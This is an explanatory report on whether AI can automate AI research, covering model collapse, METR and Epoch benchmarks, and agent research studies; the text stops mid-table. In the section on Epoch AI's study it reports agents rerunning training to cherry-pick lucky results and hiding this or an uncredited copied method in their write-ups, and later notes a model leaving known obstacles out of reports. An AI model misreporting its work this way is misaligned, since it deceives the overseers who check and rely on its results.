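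The number of tasks a company needs depends on how well the skills transfer. Scale AI's head of product for reinforcement learning environments told Kantrowitz that some transfer happens but has "fundamental limitations". This could be a serious problem for automating AI research, because companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try next. Forethought thinks that if skills continue to transfer poorly, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of their work, which could significantly delay full automation.

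### Training on AI-written text

Models can also write training text. The best-known warning about this synthetic data is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. The later models became worse at predicting real text and made mistakes that the first model would never have made. The researchers call this model collapse.

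When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model writes 1,000 documents to train the next model. Even if the first model has learned the frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of its documents mentions the disease. In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it.

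Models trained on generated text degrade much less if the original text remains in the training set. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of it in each generation, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of training small models on simple stories. The models got worse with every generation when each new set of stories replaced the last, but later models did as well as the first or better when the new stories were added to all the earlier ones.

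They also studied a simplified mathematical version. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the new data are added to the old, the second generation adds at most a quarter as much error as the first, the third at most a ninth, and so on, so the total never exceeds about 1.65 times the error of the first generation.

Companies rarely have a reason to throw away their human text, so the worst results are a poor guide to what they will experience. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, find eight different definitions of model collapse in the research and argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real danger. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even when the old data is kept, too much accumulated synthetic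 data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

Checking synthetic data can make it much more useful, because the check adds information that the model didn't have. If a model writes 100 programs and a computer keeps only the 20 that work, the next model learns from better programs than the first one usually writes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on a checked selection of synthetic data worked better than training on unchecked synthetic data, and in some cases better than training on the full set of human-written examples. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that the benefit depends partly on how biased the checker is. Synthetic data is therefore most promising in the same fields as practice tasks, where a program can check the work.

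### Forethought's replies to the objections

Forethought concludes that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. One objection is that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job before it could automate the economy, and these could take decades to collect. Forethought agrees that today's methods would need that many, but expects automated researchers to invent methods that learn from as few examples as people do. If 1,000 people in each job then recorded their screens and wore cameras, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job in four months.

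Learning methods that AI invents in a data centre would also have to work outside it. Forethought points out that a network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning method, mastered both games. Businesses might also refuse to share their data with an AI company, but Forethought expects the company to offer them a very high price or a private model that their competitors can't use. A sceptic can still object that some feedback takes years. For example, a thousand investors can't find out in four months whether a ten-year investment was wise.

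Another objection is that AI has relied on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. Forethought replies that better software means getting the same ability from less compute and data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. It accepts that progress might be half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve the feedback parameter r and could prevent an explosion, but it attributes this slowdown to a shortage of compute rather than data.

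It also acknowledges that much of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from better data. Companies have improved their data by filtering text, hiring experts and turning existing software into practice tasks. Once AI is better than the experts, it can't learn much more from them. Forethought replies that AI could make better examples by thinking for longer, and that setting and checking a hard problem is easier than solving it. This would be slower than learning from people, but it would lengthen every later step by about the same proportion. If two steps would otherwise take four months and one month, they might take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be faster.

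That reply assumes that the delay stays at about 50%, but it could grow if more advanced work is harder to check. In Forethought's example, the delay would have to grow enormously before the second step took as long as the first, but a weaker explosion would be easier to stop. With r at 1.2, for example, progress would stop accelerating if the difficulty of making good data added another 13% to the time for each successive doubling of software.

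The remaining objection Forethought considers is that an AI might match human researchers on existing methods but be worse than them at using its own inventions. AI has learned about today's methods from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If it invents a new method, the only material about it will be what AI has written, and a few papers won't be enough for a model that needs many examples. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax" and replies that AI could write a large and varied set of examples for each new method. This would take time and compute, but about as much for each method as for the last. Forethought would be surprised if all these problems together made an explosion take more than twice as long.

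### Learning from fewer examples

Several of these replies depend on AI finding ways to learn from much less data. Forethought estimates that language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Kim and colleagues found a fivefold gain in data efficiency, but closing the gap would take seven to nine gains of that size, compounded. The comparison is rough, since people also learn from what they see and do.

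Forethought argues that people prove data-efficient learning is possible, but it isn't sure that training a model from scratch will ever be as efficient. It adds that nobody knows how much more efficiently language models use data now than they used to. In-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its input without further training, may be more promising. It already takes far fewer examples than training does, but models can't yet learn this way over months, as a new employee does.

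In a comment on the newsletter version of Forethought's paper, a reader suggests that an intelligence explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI can learn about as efficiently as people. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, and there are never many examples of the newest ideas. If that is right, AI would need to learn efficiently before an explosion could begin, and couldn't gain that ability from the explosion itself. Forethought thinks AI could make up for this weakness at first by working fast, in large numbers and with constant testing, while people continue to do the parts of research that have little data.

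Higher benchmark scores wouldn't settle whether training data limits progress, even on reliable tests, because a company can raise them by buying more practice tasks. It would be much more convincing if AI designed a training method that produced an equally capable model, close to full size, from a hundredth of the usual data. The comparison would have to exclude text written by a stronger model, since that text passes on what the model learned from its own, much larger training set.

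Researchers could also give a model a few papers about a technique invented after its training and see whether it uses the technique as well as it uses older techniques. This would measure the paradigm tax directly. Forethought suggests developing a learning method on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as a computer game or specialised accounting software. People outside the project should choose the new tasks so the developers can't prepare for them.

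AI companies are still buying more human expertise. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Companies are also training models for more kinds of work, so sales could grow even if models needed fewer examples for each kind. A fall in the number of expert examples a model needs to learn each new kind of job would be clearer evidence that models are becoming less dependent on human expertise.

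## Whether tests can show how fast AI is improving

Most public evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from two measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI. Each combines results on many tasks into one number, so how fast AI seems to be improving depends partly on which tasks the testers chose and how they calculated that number.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure in March 2025. It describes 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a program, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

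These times come from skilled people who were timed doing the tasks. METR averages the times of those who succeeded. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. It can be written as:

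chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, a third of eight-hour tasks and a fifth of 16-hour tasks. Someone could truthfully give its time horizon as four hours, using a 50% success rate, or as one hour, using an 80% success rate.

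Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% figure was a record at the time, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

The margin of error can be just as large. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved more than 80% of METR's tasks, so the few it failed largely determined where the curve crossed 50%.

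New tasks can change the estimates too. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, corrected some faulty ones and retested many of the same models.

| Model | 50% horizon on the old tasks (95% interval) | On the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
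| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2–8) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |

Estimates for the old models fell and those for the new ones rose, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed.

METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to see how much errors in the human times matter. Plausible errors could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles, and the growth from one model to the next stays the same.

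That protection fails if the errors differ between short and long tasks. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, for instance, the times for those tasks would be shorter than a typical expert's, and recent growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

Doublings also differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They dispute that equal steps on the chart mean equal progress, but not that horizons have grown exponentially.

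By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours, at the edge of what METR's tasks could measure (Faster, Please!, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*). METR then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

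The November tests also included work that is harder to score, where models are improving but remain weaker. For example, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

ECI covers many more kinds of test than METR's tasks do. The difficulty is that few models have taken all the same benchmarks. Epoch AI gets around this by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, using a method from the design of human exams. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the formula:

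score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. With a set to 1, a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

This lets Epoch AI compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old benchmark, and a newer one scores 88% on it but 50% on a harder benchmark. The newer model is two units above the old one, so the harder benchmark is two units harder than the old benchmark. If a third model scores 88% on the harder benchmark, it is four units above the old model, although the two never took the same test. Epoch AI does this with about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, then rescales the units so that GPT-5 scores 150.

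In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It tried eight curves, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a particular date. It fitted the curves to earlier results and checked how well each one predicted the following six months.

On every measure except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. For time horizons, a straight line means a constant doubling time. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This looks more like a single change of pace than the start of runaway improvement. But on each measure, some curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the test doesn't rule out continuing acceleration.

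WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and AI companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the other measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so the speed-up may not apply to work that is harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave a similar warning about the estimate it made for Anthropic using the company's own index.

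### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each task has a clear goal from the start, because a program has to be able to score it. The AI doesn't work with anyone else, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

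To test how much tidiness matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. If this pattern holds more widely, results on tidy tasks overstate what AI can do today but not how fast it is improving.

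Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, though, and METR later found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. The pace of improvement may also differ. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own research and 41 times as long as Google's, and says the gap is growing.

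Some of that gap may come from whose working time is measured. In METR's test of tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher four hours might take a skilled outsider several days, and METR mostly bases its horizons on outsiders' times. This could explain a large constant difference between the two kinds of horizon, but not why the difference would grow.

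### Running out of hard tasks

Replacing a test that models have outgrown gets more expensive as they improve. Suppose METR wanted 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours, and wanted to time two people on each one. That would take 3,200 hours of specialist work. At a little over $300 an hour, it would cost a million dollars, not counting the work of writing the tasks.

Many attempts would also fail. In METR's original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. At that rate, timing two successful attempts at each new task would take nearly twice as many hours as it would if every attempt succeeded.

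The time it takes to build new tests is as much of a problem as the money. If horizons double every 3.6 months and models can manage eight-hour tasks today, they will manage 32-hour tasks in about seven months. Testers who take that long to build a new set of tasks might find that models can already do half of it.

METR can save time by estimating how long tasks take, but this adds uncertainty. Testers can also see what AI can do by giving it open problems from mathematics or science, which don't require timing a person. But an open problem is useful only until someone publishes the solution, because later models may learn it in training.

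### Answers that models have seen before

Models can also see benchmark questions during training, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose problems human programmers had checked. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, both because models had seen some of the problems and because many of the automatic checks OpenAI examined rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems makes scores too high and faulty checks make them too low, so nobody can tell from the score alone which error is larger.

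Testers can keep their questions secret, as METR does with most of its tasks. This prevents models from memorising the answers, but companies can still raise scores by training models on similar problems. The higher scores then reflect real progress at one kind of task, but they are weaker evidence that AI is getting better at work it hasn't been trained for.

### One try or many

Most benchmark scores are averages over single attempts, which can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and its mistakes are random. If a question counted only when the model got it right five times in a row, its score would fall to about 86%.

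Running a test only once can also hide differences between models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in every run, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time in its three runs. After the first run alone, the margins of error for the two models' scores overlapped.

Small error rates add up in long projects. If a project has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes the project without a mistake only about 54% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes.

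But an unreliable AI can still be useful if its successes are easy to recognise. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures are independent, three attempts will include at least one success seven times out of eight. The 50% horizon is therefore a reasonable guide for work such as speeding up code, where a program can pick out the attempt that worked. An 80% or 99% horizon would be more relevant for choosing a research direction, where nobody finds out for months which attempt was right.

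### A scale without a unit

Even a reliable test with fresh questions might not show how much better one model is than another. Lewis contrasts ECI with temperature. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30, but nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 on ECI is the same improvement as going from 150 to 160. ECI's formula makes them equal by assumption, and a different formula could fit the benchmark results about as well.

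Time horizons are measured in hours, a fixed unit, but the shape of the trend still depends on the choice of measure. Lewis found that a model's time horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points it gains on METR's tasks. The same results therefore form a steep exponential when plotted in hours and a much straighter line when plotted as the share of tasks solved. Lewis suggests that the exponential may reflect people more than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them.

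He also points out that treating hours as units of capability has an odd consequence. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so the step between them would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5, including the invention of the computer.

Lewis has a related objection to Epoch AI's finding of an acceleration in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared around the same time as reasoning models, and most tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which those models are good at. The newer benchmarks also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply. So ECI could have started rising faster partly because the tests changed. That explanation would also fit the lack of acceleration on WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, but Lewis calls the evidence for it far from conclusive.

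Lewis is right that test scores can't show how many times more capable AI has become, but the debate about self-improvement can partly do without that number, because score gains can be converted into compute, which has a real unit. In Epoch AI's data, tripling training compute adds about seven ECI points, so a gain of 14 points is equivalent to using about nine times the compute. If a company gets that gain from better methods in six months instead of a year, its research has sped up, whatever the gain means in terms of intelligence. The conversion still has to be checked with newer models, since tripling compute might not always add seven points.

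OpenAI has proposed perplexity as another measure with a clear mathematical meaning. It measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI published its models' results in November 2026 and suggested that other companies do the same.

Perplexity measures only what a model learns in its main training run, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came from training after that run. Companies also divide text into pieces differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare.

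### Weak tests slow research too

A researcher choosing between two versions of a model only has to know which is better, so it hardly matters that test scores have no unit. But most improvements are small, so the test must be precise enough to detect them.

Suppose a change raises a model's true score from 70% to 71%. On a test with 500 questions, chance alone can move each version's score by up to four points either way, so the better version will often score lower. If the two versions answered separate sets, each set would need about 16,000 questions for the one-point difference to stand out clearly from chance even half the time. Giving both versions the same questions reduces that number, though it may still be large.

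The problem gets worse when models are close to full marks. A model that scores 98% on the same test gets ten questions wrong. If a change halves the error rate, the new version gets five wrong. That difference could easily be luck, so the researcher might throw the change away.

For the main training run, researchers can use perplexity instead. A test text can contain millions of tokens, so small differences are much easier to see. But as Lambert pointed out, better prediction doesn't always make a model more useful, and researchers have no equally precise measure of good judgement or of skill at long projects.

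Good tests become more important as the number of automated researchers grows. If agents try 1,000 changes that do nothing, and each has a 1 in 40 chance of looking clearly better by luck, they will report about 25 false improvements. Testing those 25 again would remove nearly all of them but use more of the company's experiment compute.

Automated researchers could help by writing better tests, but so far they are poor at it. METR's November report included a task in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

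## Whether AI agents can do AI research on their own

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that an automated researcher would have to master, including designing tests. Epoch AI modelled the list on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs and their tasks. Economists use O\*NET to estimate which work AI might take over, but its descriptions are too vague to track progress in AI research. Epoch AI's descriptions are much more specific, and one group of tasks, for instance, covers watching training runs and catching problems as they arise.

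The list has six categories, which OpenAI summarises roughly like this:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and chips |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, how customers use them, outside research |
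| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

Epoch AI also rates how far AI has automated each task, from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does. At 3, it does large pieces under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no help. These ratings are subjective and date from June 2026. The list of tasks could also go out of date, because AI may not do research the way people do. For example, it might never need to write a memo summarising its findings.

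Research taste matters most in deciding and designing, where a bad choice can waste weeks of work in the other categories. It is much harder to test than coding, so there is less evidence on it.

### Beating a known record

Agents do best when a program can score their work. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in as little time as possible. Each record builds on earlier ones, so the list of records shows who contributed what. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* counts four recent improvements whose entries credit help from AI systems. The company Prime Intellect also had agents search through thousands of possible training set-ups, and reports that they beat its human baseline, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

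People made the deeper changes that the apple-picking essay describes. In October 2024, a method called Muon cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Muon changes how the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers, which is a bigger step than finding better settings for an existing method.

AI's contributions can still surpass the best human work. TTT-Discover, an AI system, improved a piece of chip code from AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the system used a strategy similar to that of the best people but executed it better.

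Much of the yearly progress in AI consists of small and medium gains, so agents that find many of them could speed up research without inventing a method as significant as Muon. But the speedrun involves only one small model and one score. This assessment would also change if an agent contributed even one method that researchers then adopted elsewhere. That could happen at any time, and the method would appear on the public list.

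### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tried to test for that kind of invention directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that had to devise a training method as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. Each agent had a strong existing method to improve on, 3,000 GPU-hours (100 chips running for 30 hours), and no internet access.

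*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the human method, called SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model gets only a score for each attempt. If its program crashes because of a missing file, the score is zero, which doesn't show that the file was missing. SDPO also uses the error message, so training can correct the part of the attempt that went wrong.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar training time, the figure fell to 15%. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

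Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. If someone runs a useless method ten times and compares the best result with a single run of the old method, the useless method will look better ten times out of eleven. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. People had to check everything the agents reported, which used up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

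GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished the study. Both had apparently learned about SDPO in training, so they didn't have to invent it. Astra got the highest score using a partial copy of SDPO, which it didn't acknowledge in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score when it had the text of the paper. The agents therefore had trouble making a known idea work, as well as coming up with new ones.

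The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because people usually publish the ideas that worked, so it leaves out research teams that used 3,000 GPU-hours and found nothing. A fairer test would give several human teams the same starting point and budget. Epoch AI has also tried only one paper so far.

Owen and Bye expect their result to become outdated. They say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. The test itself will need replacing even sooner than the scores, because new models will know about SDPO. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise with other papers.

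### Answering an open question

Epoch AI's agents had a score to improve, but much research has none. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents would do without one. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an agent each paper's main question and asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's answer.

They chose this method because ordinary peer review is a poor test. AI systems have already written papers that passed it, including one at a workshop in 2025. But when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Generating papers is also cheap, so a company can submit many and mention only those that are accepted. If reviewers accept one weak paper in ten, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance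 of getting at least one accepted.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when data in a table has changed so much that a model trained on older data may no longer handle it well. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional chips for experiments, and full web access. It could also start other agents to help and ask AI reviewers to comment on its drafts.

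The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the data and experiments were poorly chosen and the writing was very hard to follow.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault. Most of the colleagues Kirgis and his team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both authors said these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

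The agents struggled when those ideas didn't work immediately. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent ran weak tests of six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, but they added caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

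The agents reported their failures honestly, unlike those in Epoch AI's study, possibly because Epoch AI's agents could raise a number by repeating runs and these agents had no number to raise. The models also differed, so the comparison is weak evidence.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge another possible bias, since some of them were already known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely. The original authors had spent months on their work, while the agents had six days. But more time would probably not have helped, because the agents stopped exploring after a few hours and the graders objected mainly to the agents' choices.

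The models are already old for this field. A second attempt at the question about tables, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, though this agent did find real-world data and used its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the study with newer models.

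Some of the failures look easier to fix than others. The agents lost track of time and forgot instructions, such as the limit on the paper's length, but better software around the model could track the time and enforce the instructions. Knowing when to abandon an approach is harder to build in.

### Whether research taste can be trained

These failures of judgement seem to conflict with TasteVal, in which the best model needed less than half the computing time of human experts to reach the same result. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured only the part of research taste that concerns experiments, on problems they had already defined, whereas Kirgis's agents also had to decide what would count as a good answer. The best model in TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5, was also newer.

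Researchers can train a model to judge which experiments are worth running. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes an agent that can propose far more changes than it can test. When a second model chose the most promising ones, the agent took about 15 hours to reach a level of performance that would otherwise have taken 24. This training requires records of experiments and their results, which companies have in large numbers. It doesn't obviously help with research questions where nobody has a way to score the results.

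The AI reviewer in Kirgis's study may offer a way around that, since it criticised the drafts for many of the same reasons as the human graders. If such a reviewer can tell good research from bad, a company could use it to score attempts in reinforcement learning, which would make open questions more like verifiable tasks. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues could learn more by having it review the human papers too.

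An agent working on a mathematical proof can run a proof checker to find out whether the proof is correct. But Kirgis's agents had to work out for themselves whether a disappointing result came from a bad idea or a bad experiment, and they usually concluded that the idea was bad.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study for a wider audience, expects quick progress on tasks where success is easy to check, such as making models run faster. It doubts that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. Whether it could depends on how much of the progress in leading models requires open-ended research, which nobody has measured.

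### What happens inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents, which are closer to the real job than any of these tests. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The success rate varies a lot by type of work, according to OpenAI's figures, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

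| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication, all tasks | 69% |
| Analysis, all tasks | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Agents are much better at watching a training run than at starting one. They are also weak at building training environments, which companies need in large numbers to continue reinforcement learning. The table has no row for deciding what to research. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories in September, high-level planning made up a tiny part of it.

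In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October, its agents still failed at about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked alone. This is compatible with the announcement because OpenAI's definition includes human direction. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That is closer to 3 than to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

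OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for self-improvement, the first model it has released at that level. FutureSearch (2026) reports that Google says its Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of the company's warning levels for AI research, one for automating it and the other for accelerating it. Each company sets its own levels, so we can't tell from the ratings which model is the better researcher.

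People still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest models, but Codex contributed more to pre-training (the main training run) for the second model than for the first. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Codex helped with ideas only for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. One researcher thought of that model's main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

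These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to credit either side with a good idea that came out of a conversation. Still, for one part of the work, the finding that all the ideas came from people held for only about two months.

OpenAI's staff also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced sloppy work that needed close checking. Newer models may not fix this. Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work.

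### Minutes or hours

The success rates inside AI companies look very low compared with METR's time horizons, which now reach 27 hours for public models. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates from benchmarks would be roughly six and nine hours.

Naam concludes that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about AI research, and that the gap between benchmark results and real research performance is growing. Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. But several factors besides weak AI could make the gap look so large.

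Naam estimates the benchmark side of his comparison using a rule of thumb that a model's 80% horizon doubles with every five points it gains on ECI. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for the newest models. The longest 80% horizon on his chart of METR's results is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, compared with the 33 times he gets from ECI.

METR uses outsiders' working times, which may account for a factor of about ten and would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam knows that METR uses these times but thinks the gap is too big for them to explain.

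The choice of 80% matters even more. The table below applies METR's formula to OpenAI's success rates, treating the tasks as three and six hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
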